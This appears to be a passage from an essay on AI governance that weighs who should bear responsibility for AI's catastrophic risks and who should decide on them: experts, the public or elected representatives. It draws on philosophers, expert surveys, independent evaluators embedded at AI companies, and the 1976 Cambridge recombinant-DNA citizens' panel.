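A nurse and the head of a chip company differ too much in money, power and knowledge for equality to mean that everyone does the same amount. Persson and Hedlund think a fair spread of AI's risks and benefits is the more promising aim, and they expect it to be easier to achieve if more kinds of people take part in the decisions. This conflicts with desert, under which companies get more responsibility because they create the risk. That responsibility may also give these already influential companies more influence.

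In the climate debate, people usually treat need as a reason for poor and vulnerable countries to do less, because these countries have enough to cope with. Persson and Hedlund worry that this approach would backfire with AI, because they think responsibility and influence have to go together. For example, an annual meeting would be acting irrationally if it made the board responsible for an organisation's finances and then barred it from making financial decisions. If vulnerable people have less responsibility for AI, others may use this as an excuse to give them less influence. Giving them more responsibility will put others under pressure to listen to them.

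The example of the board is a good reason not to give people duties without the means to carry them out, but a weaker reason to give them duties in the hope that the means will follow. A child who sleeps above the boiler may be the first to breathe the fumes, but nobody would put him in charge of it to make the neighbours take him seriously. Vulnerable people already have a claim to a say because the risk falls on them, and they shouldn't have to take on extra work to earn it. If governments assign the duties first, the people most at risk may never gain the influence they were meant to get, and they will also be the ones who failed to do their part.

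Under the other principles, people can only be responsible for what they are able to do. But Persson and Hedlund think that if there is a good reason for someone to take on more responsibility, she may have a duty to become more able, and people and institutions who can help her may have a duty to do so. They think knowledge of ethics, politics or poor countries' economies could be just as useful as technical skills such as coding.

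The public's ignorance is a worse excuse for those who cause it. For example, an AI company that keeps its test results secret can't fairly say that the public knows too little to be consulted.

### Who gains, and who is already organised?

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a rival account while thinking about sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap T-shirt hasn't done anything to the woman who sewed it, and the factory owner can often say, with some truth, that competitors would undercut him if he paid more. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Young argues that everyone whose actions help keep such a system going shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, whether or not they deserve blame.

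Some people have more responsibility than others, and Young suggests four measures of how much a person should do. Power is how much influence the person has over the system. Privilege is how much they gain from it, since people who gain a lot can usually change without serious hardship. Interest is how much they need the system to change, so even victims have some responsibility. Collective ability is how easily they can act through a group that already exists, such as a union or a church.

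Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Young's approach to AI. Much of her evidence is about the workers, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, who label the data that companies use to train models. Like the sweatshop workers Young wrote about, they often have very short contracts, long hours and pay at or below what they need to live on. Buddeberg follows Young in arguing that the workers share responsibility for changing these conditions, though less than people with more power do. She also extends shared responsibility to physical dangers, including military uses of AI.

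Young's model fits badly paid data work better than it fits the risk of extinction. It covers harms that arise when many people follow ordinary rules and no particular person causes the harm. The most advanced AI systems are being built by a few identifiable companies. If they are taking an unacceptable risk with everyone's lives, this looks more like ordinary wrongdoing than like buying a T-shirt made in a sweatshop. The race between the companies, and the part investors and customers play in funding it, are closer to what Young had in mind.

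Her measures still help with people outside the companies, though interest is less useful than usual when the danger is extinction, because everyone has an interest in not dying. Privilege still distinguishes a shareholder from a retired teacher. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) discusses a similar principle, under which those who benefit from something harmful should help to deal with the harm. Hedlund notes that this principle is hard to apply to AI because most of the benefits are still to come and nobody can estimate them well. But it can already be applied to a shareholder whose stake has tripled, because that person has already benefited.

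Persson and Hedlund's list most lacks a measure of collective ability. An engineer who objects to a training run can refuse to work on it, but her manager will probably find someone else. If she belongs to a team of 30 who share her objection, and they all refuse, the run may not happen. By Young's reasoning, she has a greater responsibility than an equally worried engineer who works alone, because she already has a group she can ask to act with her. The retired teacher may also have more responsibility than she thinks if her old union has an office that writes to ministers. Using an existing group is usually much easier than creating one, so it is a sensible place for somebody with one of Collins's duties to start.

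### Whom do experts hold responsible?

For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed experts at universities, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and campaign groups. The interviewees disagreed about a good deal, but many thought that people with more influence over AI should take more responsibility for it. Hedlund and Persson had chosen them for their own influence, so those who held this view were in effect saying that people like themselves should do more. They may have been accepting a greater duty, but the same view could also be used to argue for leaving people like them in charge.

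*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. This method, called a Delphi study, is meant to stop people from simply following whoever is most famous. The experts rated responsibility for each of 24 kinds of AI risk from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

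Across most of the risks, the median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI got only 2 or 3, and users were rated at most moderately responsible. On a similar scale for vulnerability, users and the affected public scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while developers typically scored 3 or 4. One expert wrote that ordinary people lack "the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks, and that giving them responsibility could make things worse. Persson and Hedlund would reply that people's lack of leverage is a reason to give them some.

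People often face dangers that others are responsible for preventing, as airline passengers do when they rely on mechanics to service the engines. But Saeri and colleagues point out that industries like aviation have compulsory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible people take care, while AI has few equivalents. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the burden of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

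The experts also thought that the responsible parties could reduce the risk a lot. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities over five years at about 22% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 12% with practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The precautions were left vague, so different experts may have imagined different ones. Still, a group that could roughly halve such a risk at a reasonable price has a strong duty to try.

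The ratings are weaker evidence about who has a duty to act than they seem. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to consider three things together under "responsibility": who should take the lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. An expert who gave the public a 2 might have meant that people needn't do anything, or that they should but can't. The experts were also all AI specialists, 79% of them from Europe or North America. They know more than most people about who is able to fix a model, but that doesn't make them authorities on who ought to. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, and that more data wouldn't settle them.

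### Does "everyone is responsible" let the powerful off?

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for the whole. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Hedlund gives the example of several contractors who are each responsible for one part of a project. If every part is fine but the project is a disaster, each contractor can say they did their own part well.

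One company makes the chips for an AI system, another runs the data centre, a third trains the model, a fourth builds an app with it, and a customer uses the app in a way none of them expected. Each can find a reason why safety was mainly somebody else's job. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* describes researchers in other fields who did the same, leaving safety to experts who knew more about it, to the applied scientists who would later use their results, or to the companies that would profit from them.

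Sharing responsibility can also be a way of avoiding it. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, most developers and clinicians said that no single person or organisation could be responsible for medical AI, and that everyone had to share responsibility. Many of the questions about responsibility came from a wish to limit clinicians' liability. Patients thought that the health system or their clinician should decide whether a tool was safe. Most of them also wanted to know who would help if a prediction was wrong, and they could reasonably expect a more specific answer than "all of us".

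Like more powerful people, some members of the public interviewed for *Cautious optimism* said that "responsibility comes from everyone", although one was adamant that users should never be held accountable. The developers' case for sharing responsibility is reasonable, since a hospital can misuse a good model and a developer can't supervise every ward.

Giving the public some responsibility doesn't have to leave OpenAI with less. People who fear that sharing responsibility lets others off often assume there is a fixed amount to divide. But if swimmers see somebody drowning, they should shout, and the lifeguard's duty to dive in is as strong as before. Young similarly thinks that shoppers share a duty to change the system, but that this doesn't reduce a factory owner's responsibility for locking the fire exits.

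In practice, lifeguards might watch less carefully on a crowded beach, much as the students on the intercom were slower to help when they thought others were listening. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which a responsibility that many people share ends up belonging to nobody. They conclude that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility, and that everyone else should add protection without replacing them.

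Dividing up responsibility can also leave some of it unassigned. Hedlund studied the documents behind the European Union's plans for AI, from the first calls for rules in 2016 to the proposed law of April 2021. The process made designers and other technical experts responsible for building ethics into AI, but left open whose values they should build in. Hedlund found that competitiveness was the main value throughout, and that people from the AI industry dominated the expert group. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person across most tasks, received little attention and gradually dropped out of the discussion. The final law did include rules for general-purpose models, but for several years officials had made almost no one responsible for a risk that could affect everybody, even as they assigned other responsibilities for AI.

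This can happen without anyone acting badly, so telling everyone to care more won't prevent it. It helps to name who has each job, what they must do by when, and what happens if they don't. Several of Hedlund and Persson's interviewees already thought of responsibility as a list of concrete measures. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, whom Buddeberg also draws on, held that all of us share responsibility for discovering problems and for making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. On his view, a bus driver who doesn't know how to test a model for dangerous abilities still shares a duty to see that someone in particular is required to test it.

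Assigning responsibility to the right groups may not be enough, because developers and governments, which the experts hold most responsible, can fail together. A developer that fears its rivals has a reason to ask for weaker rules, and a government that fears losing a race to another country has a reason to agree. Each can then use the other's decision as an excuse. If that happens, the public will need to act on its own share of the responsibility, even though it has less power than either group and much less information.

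## Can the decision be left to experts?

Giving the public more information would only partly help, because most people couldn't interpret a frontier model's test results. Whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus is a question about virology and machine learning, and people can't settle it by voting. It seems sensible to leave the decision to experts who can answer that question.

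In 1960 an American drug company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already selling well in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer handling the application, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. The company complained to her superiors. By the time doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961, she had kept it off the American market for over a year. If Americans had voted on thalidomide in 1960, they would probably have approved it, since it helped people sleep and hardly anyone had heard of harm.

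The case for experts is even stronger when a mistake is irreversible. Democracies usually cope with ignorance by trying things and changing course. Voters who dislike a new tax, for example, can vote out the government that introduced it. A society can't correct a mistake that causes human extinction, so it seems to need the people most likely to be right the first time.

### "What makes you boss?"

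The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that they should therefore be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A heating engineer may know better than all ten households which boiler they should buy, but that doesn't entitle her to install it without their consent and charge them for it.

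The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), and said that his question sometimes has a good answer. Kelsey had a good answer because she was using authority that the public's representatives had delegated. A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and Congress could have repealed it. The experts who assess an AI company's models are mostly its own employees, and nobody elected the people they work for.

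Estlund argues that expertise alone can't give anyone authority over others, because power over people needs a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept. A reasonable citizen can be mistaken, but he can't object to an arrangement merely because it doesn't make him king. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, but it doesn't follow that a country would do better by giving its educated citizens extra votes. If the people who sought an education were more racist than everyone else, even after getting it, their racism might cancel out the benefit of what they had learned. The same worry applies to AI researchers, who know a great deal about AI but are also unusually likely to have wanted to build it.

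Some philosophers think this argument would also rule out democracy. Thomas Mulligan argues that no system of government can pass Estlund's test, because reasonable people can object to any of them. Estlund can reply that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that a neighbour is wiser than they are. That gives democracy an advantage, but it doesn't mean that every reasonable person would accept it.

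Jason Brennan argues instead that ignorance takes away a person's right to rule, because incompetent voters impose bad decisions on other people. He doesn't claim that knowledge gives anyone that right. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes this answer as clever. It is a good argument, but it is awkward for AI companies. If people shouldn't impose risks they don't understand on their neighbours, neither should an engineer who can't say within a factor of ten how likely her system is to kill everyone.

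Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that Estlund hasn't ruled out every form of rule by experts, but he offers a more practical reason for caution. The way a group decides can change what it is able to do, so a process that makes slightly worse choices can still get better results if it has better options to choose from. A committee of experts might choose the ideal limit on AI training and find that half the world ignores it, while a slower public process might choose a slightly worse limit that people obey.

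### Dahl and the nuclear guardians

Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its best-known wording, thought nuclear weapons were about the best case for leaving decisions to experts, because few subjects are as complex and none has larger consequences. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he called rule by a small minority with superior knowledge and virtue "guardianship", traced the idea to Plato, and argued against it even for nuclear weapons.

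Dahl's lecture *Las armas nucleares* (1985), which he took from the book, begins with questions that strategists can't answer by learning more about missiles. May a country risk nuclear war in order to deter one? If the Soviet Union had already launched its weapons, would retaliating serve any purpose other than revenge? When would surrender be better than fighting on? Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially good at answering such questions, and he suspected that their training might even blunt their moral sense.

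He wasn't very impressed by their technical record either. American planners had decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics using little more than common sense predicted that the Soviets would do the same. They did, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. According to the official who had charge of it for years, no president could open the "Football", the locked case with the codes for ordering a nuclear strike. Only the head of the White House military office and some junior officers and aides knew the combination.

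Dahl's best argument concerns uncertainty. He asks readers to compare two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes anyway, virtually every American dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. An expert might help estimate the probabilities, but no amount of expertise shows which gamble to take, and Dahl doubted that experts reason about gambles better than anyone else. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most chose the certain option. When they described the same choice differently, most people switched, and sophisticated respondents did so as often as naive ones.

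Dahl agreed that people can delegate complicated decisions and still be free, but only where they know enough to understand the terms on which they are delegating. Otherwise, he wrote in the book, "we simply lose control over crucial decisions" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy*). He called this alienating authority. It amounts to abdication, though people can do it while still holding elections and believing they are in charge.

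Defenders of expert control of nuclear weapons can point out that nobody has used one in war since 1945. That is some evidence in their favor, though luck could also explain it. Nuclear weapons may also be a poor fit for democracy, whoever controls them. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren examines different views of what nuclear strategy requires and concludes that none of them makes it compatible enough with democracy. One difficulty is that a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack. AI companies can't cite such time pressure for most of their decisions, because training a frontier model takes months and companies usually plan it long in advance.

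### Can citizens choose the aims and leave the means to experts?

If experts know more about means but have no special authority over ends, different people could decide each. Thomas Christiano has defended a division of this kind for decades. In a passage quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017), he admits that citizens can hardly know how best to achieve their political aims, because acquiring that knowledge "would require that we abandon the division of labor in society". In his model, citizens therefore choose the aims, including how much of one to give up for another, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. Citizens can do this as equals because there is no uncontroversial way to identify experts on what a society should want.

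The public might decide that the total risk of extinction from AI must stay below one in a thousand and leave engineers to work out which models meet that limit. This is appealing because it asks people for the sort of judgement they can make, and it stops a company's engineers from deciding what everybody else's life is worth.

But Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, calls his own model incomplete. Citizens who choose an aim have little control unless they can be reasonably confident that officials are pursuing it. That takes factual knowledge, which better-off and better-educated people tend to have more of. Christiano doesn't despair, though. He points out that people do badly on surveys about the food they eat and the machines they use, yet they choose products that suit them fairly well because they rely on cues from people who know more.

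Shoppers, though, find out when a toaster doesn't work, and they can return it and trust the reviewer a bit less next time. An AI system that will cause a catastrophe in three years may work well until then, so a citizen who relied on the wrong cue gets no warning.

### Values inside the numbers

A deeper difficulty is that experts have to make value judgements before they can tell the public how large the risk is.

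Chauncey Starr was an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes his view that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks but not decide which are acceptable. He took it as a sign of autocracy if technical experts did both. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that nobody has agreed on such limits for AI, and that industry labs and AI safety organisations have set their own instead.

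If Starr's number were applied to AI worldwide, it would permit 800,000 deaths a year among eight billion people. It would also permit a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everybody dies, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people would think the second is far worse, since extinction would leave no survivors and no future generations. Starr knew that the risk to an individual differs from the risk of one event killing many people, and that societies care about both. An expert who reports only one of these risks influences the decision, perhaps without noticing.

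Experts' estimates of existential risk also depend on how they define it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, by this definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but without major technological progress, is an existential catastrophe, though most people would presumably welcome it. If one expert includes that future and another doesn't, they can report different levels of existential risk even if they agree about everything that might happen. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, and involving the public in the judgements that remain. Asking experts for the probability that everyone dies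 would remove this confusion.

Leaving the decision to experts wouldn't remove the need to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that before scientists make a claim, they have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. *Expert responsibility in AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2024) extends this argument to AI experts outside science. Suppose an evaluator must call a model either safe or dangerous. Let *D* be the harm from holding back a safe model, *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that this one is dangerous. She should call it dangerous if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*). Her threshold is 10% if she thinks releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, and 0.1% if she thinks it is 999 times as bad. Two evaluators who both put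 the probability at 2% could therefore give the public opposite answers.

When they can, experts should report the estimated risk, such as 2%, and let the public decide how much risk is acceptable. But to produce that estimate, an evaluator must also choose which tests to run, when to stop looking, and whether to treat a strange result as a fault in the test or a warning. Her choices depend partly on how bad she thinks it would be to miss something. Experts can reduce the influence of their values by disclosing these choices, but they can't eliminate it.

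### 101 voters

A crowd may not need to defer to experts. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a large group of mediocre judges can almost always be right. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each person has a 60% chance of being right and judges independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each person is right less than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

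| Number of voters | Chance the majority is right if each is right 60% of the time | Chance the majority is right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With enough voters, a majority can be very reliable even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. If about 10,000 people vote independently and each is right 51% of the time, the majority will be right roughly 98% of the time. A national vote on whether superintelligence is safe would be nearly infallible if its voters met the same conditions.

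Independence is the first assumption to fail. If 51 of the 101 voters read the same newsletter and vote as it recommends, its recommendation always wins, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. If only 21 voters follow the newsletter and the other 80 vote independently, the majority's chance of being right still falls from 98% to about 71%. Most people learn about AI from a few news stories, a few famous scientists and some films about robots, so a vote by 100 million of them might contain far fewer than 100 million independent judgements.

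The assumption that people are usually right is just as doubtful. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained when she said it would, but nobody can check how often people are right about whether a new kind of AI will cause extinction. The average person could be right 60% of the time or 40%. Under the theorem, the majority of a large group would almost certainly be right in the first case and wrong in the second. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it can't determine how much risk to accept.

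These doubts aren't a reason to trust a crowd of experts instead. AI researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and often work for the same few companies, so their judgements aren't independent either.

An older argument for including more people doesn't require them to be independent. Estlund attributes to Aristotle the idea that the wisest person will usually decide better with others than alone, much as several top students working together would do better on a test than the best student in the class. This is a reason to discuss AI risk widely, but as Estlund notes, it isn't yet a reason to give everyone a vote, because the wisest could listen to the discussion and then decide by themselves.

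### Which engineer should the residents believe?

One engineer told the ten households that their boiler might poison them, and another said the crack in the flue was harmless. Deferring to experts won't help the residents until they know which one to trust. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that this problem undermines experts' claim to rule. People benefit from obeying an expert if they would otherwise make worse decisions, but they gain nothing if finding the right expert is as hard as making the decision themselves. And if different citizens have good reason to trust different experts, no single expert has authority over all of them.

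The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which suggests five kinds of evidence a layperson can use. The residents could watch the engineers debate and notice who answers the other's objections. They could ask other engineers, check qualifications, and find out whether either engineer sells boilers. They could also check how often each has been right before, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence available to a novice. He warned against relying on the number of experts who agree. If nine engineers agree with the first because she trained them and they believe whatever she says, their agreement adds almost no evidence that she is right.

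Elizabeth Anderson made the task look easier still in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argued that an ordinary person with internet access can judge whether scientists are qualified, honest and willing to answer criticism, and then check whether the trustworthy ones agree. This method works well for her example, global warming, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing it.

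AI researchers agree far less than that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The late 2025 survey by Saeri and colleagues gave the 22% figure for a catastrophe within five years. The surveys are compatible, because a catastrophe that kills a million people is much more likely than extinction, but a newspaper reader could easily think they conflict.

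Grace and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect on forecasts. When asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled view. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Judged by track record, the most useful of Goldman's tests, AI researchers as a group don't look like reliable forecasters of AI, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

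A layperson can also ask who employs the experts. According to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on building more powerful models has a reason to believe those models are safe, so it is more telling when one says they are not, as Hubinger did while working for Anthropic. Sceptics reply that calling a product terrifyingly powerful also advertises it, but that objection is harder to make about Coxon, who resigned.

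Researchers without a financial interest can be partisan too. Dahl quotes John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny said he had met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on the religious, and who presented as certain what they knew to be only a small possibility. A layperson can at least watch for this kind of overconfidence, since an expert who explains what would change his mind is usually more reliable than one who has never been in doubt.

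### Outside experts inside the companies

All of these tests work better if some of the experts don't work for the company but can see its internal information. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving such experts access.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR researchers got company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

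OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how redaction can limit what the public learns from a report. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models improve one another might lose control quickly. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable,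 since publishing evidence that would speed up a race might make everyone less safe. But the public then has to take METR's conclusions on trust, and can't use Goldman's first test, which is to compare the experts' arguments.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to the company and there only for as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

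METR's published reviews partly answer the worry that it is too close to AI companies to criticize them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

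The worry about power is harder to answer. If METR concluded that a model was far too dangerous, it could publish that, but someone else would have to act on it. Embedded evaluators help most with the part of Christiano's model that he found missing, because they give citizens some grounds for confidence about what a company is doing. But nobody has asked the public what it wants, so evaluators can't tell the company.

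### Cambridge, 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some worried that this might create a new disease, and in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to put off the most dangerous ones for now. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4.

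People often cite Asilomar as proof that experts can restrain themselves, and it was impressive that scientists halted promising research before anyone had been harmed. But the scientists also chose the agenda, and nobody consulted the people who lived next to the laboratories. The agenda focused on laboratory safety and mostly left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes.

Some of those people lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an old biology building with a well-known ant problem. Harvard's scientists disagreed about the plan. Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed it, while others thought the danger slight. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with Harvard for years, held public hearings that summer and warned of incurable diseases and even a monster. He wanted a two-year ban, but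 in July the city council instead asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a three-month pause, which it later extended. The council also set up a citizens' panel to investigate.

The city manager appointed eight residents, among them a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them worked on the spliced material, called recombinant DNA. They met for months, often twice a week, and spent more than 100 hours on the subject. They visited laboratories, questioned scientists on both sides, and held a mock trial in which the two camps cross-examined each other. In effect, they were using Goldman's first test, with much more time than a newspaper reader has.

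In January 1977 the panel unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines and some extra safeguards. Laboratories would have to train their staff, test for organisms that might escape or resist antibiotics, and answer to a city biohazards committee. The panel's report also said that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". In February the council passed a law based on these recommendations, the first of its kind in the United States. No epidemic followed, and the federal government later relaxed its guidelines as evidence of safety built up. Cambridge became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, and companies seem to have liked knowing what the rules were.

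The residents departed from Christiano's division of labour. They judged how much risk their city should accept, and then improved on the means the experts had chosen. This suggests that laypeople can handle technical questions, though these laypeople were few, had half a year, and could consult some of the best biologists in the world.

AI would be harder for a panel like Cambridge's to handle. That panel judged one laboratory, and the work stopped while it deliberated. A city council can't pause a training run in another state, and few AI companies would wait seven months for eight outsiders to learn about neural networks. The Cambridge panel also left out people who shared the risk, a problem that AI makes much worse. An escaped germ wouldn't have stopped at the city limits, but the residents of neighbouring Somerville had no part in the decision.

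### Requiring both scientists and the public to agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, would give both experts and the public a veto. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it.

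The two conditions match the distinction between facts and aims quite well. Scientists would judge whether people could control the system, and the public would decide whether it wants one. The public might reasonably refuse even if scientists were satisfied, because a perfectly controllable superintelligence would still do whatever its owners told it to.

Two vetoes are also safer than one if they are independent. Suppose scientists would approve an unsafe system 10% of the time, and so would the public. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it only 1% of the time. But if the public simply believes what scientists tell it, the chance is still 10%. A second independent veto also blocks more safe systems. If each group would approve a safe system 80% of the time, and their judgements are again unrelated, both will approve it only 64% of the time, so the world would miss out on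 its benefits 36% of the time.

Critics can fairly ask why the prohibition itself doesn't need a scientific consensus and strong public support. The best answer is that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. This is a good reason to make caution the default, but not a complete one, because deaths from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured are also irreversible.

The demand for consensus raises a more practical problem, because it isn't obvious how scientists could agree on whether a superintelligence is safe if nobody may build one. Engineers convinced the world that aeroplanes were safe largely by flying them. Scientists might learn enough from weaker systems, or from mathematical proofs about how a system will behave. They might also never agree, in which case the temporary prohibition would become permanent. If some signatories would be content with that, they should say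 so.

A consensus can also form for bad reasons. If researchers who think superintelligence is too dangerous leave the field, as Coxon left Anthropic, those who remain will agree more with one another, even though nobody has learned anything. A count of expert opinion would have to include people who had left, and probably people in neighbouring fields such as computer security, and somebody would have to decide whom to count.

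Somebody would also have to decide what "broad" and "strong" mean, and which country's public counts. The statement doesn't specify who. In Cambridge, the nine members of the city council decided, and residents who disliked the result could vote them out.

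## Can the decision be left to elected representatives?

The main advantage of leaving the decision to politicians is that voters can remove them, which they can't do to the chief executive of an AI company. Most people already leave most dangers to politicians. Someone who votes every few years and otherwise leaves the safety of nuclear power stations to the government doesn't seem to be neglecting a duty, so it isn't obvious why AI should be different.

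### What an election hands over

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that to represent people is to "make present again" those who aren't in the room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished how representatives get their position (authorisation) from whether anyone can punish them for what they do with it (accountability). An election provides both, since voters can remove a senator and choose the next one with the same vote. AI executives are neither authorised by the public nor accountable to it.

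A senator can win a fair election and face the voters again six years later while knowing nothing about AI. Authorisation and accountability show that she holds her office legitimately, but not that she does the job well. Pitkin had a separate standard for that, which is whether the representative serves the interests of the people she represents.

People have long disagreed about whether representatives should follow voters' instructions or their own judgment. In November 1774, Edmund Burke had just been elected to Parliament for Bristol. The city's other new member had promised to follow voters' instructions, but Burke refused to do so in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment." He promised to give voters' opinions great weight, but argued that if their instructions were binding, they would be deciding before the debate,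 perhaps three hundred miles from the people who heard the arguments.

Theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who uses his own judgement a trustee, although voters can delegate a decision to either. Burke acted as a trustee, and by 1780 he had annoyed voters in Bristol by supporting freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics. He withdrew from that year's election when it became clear he would lose.

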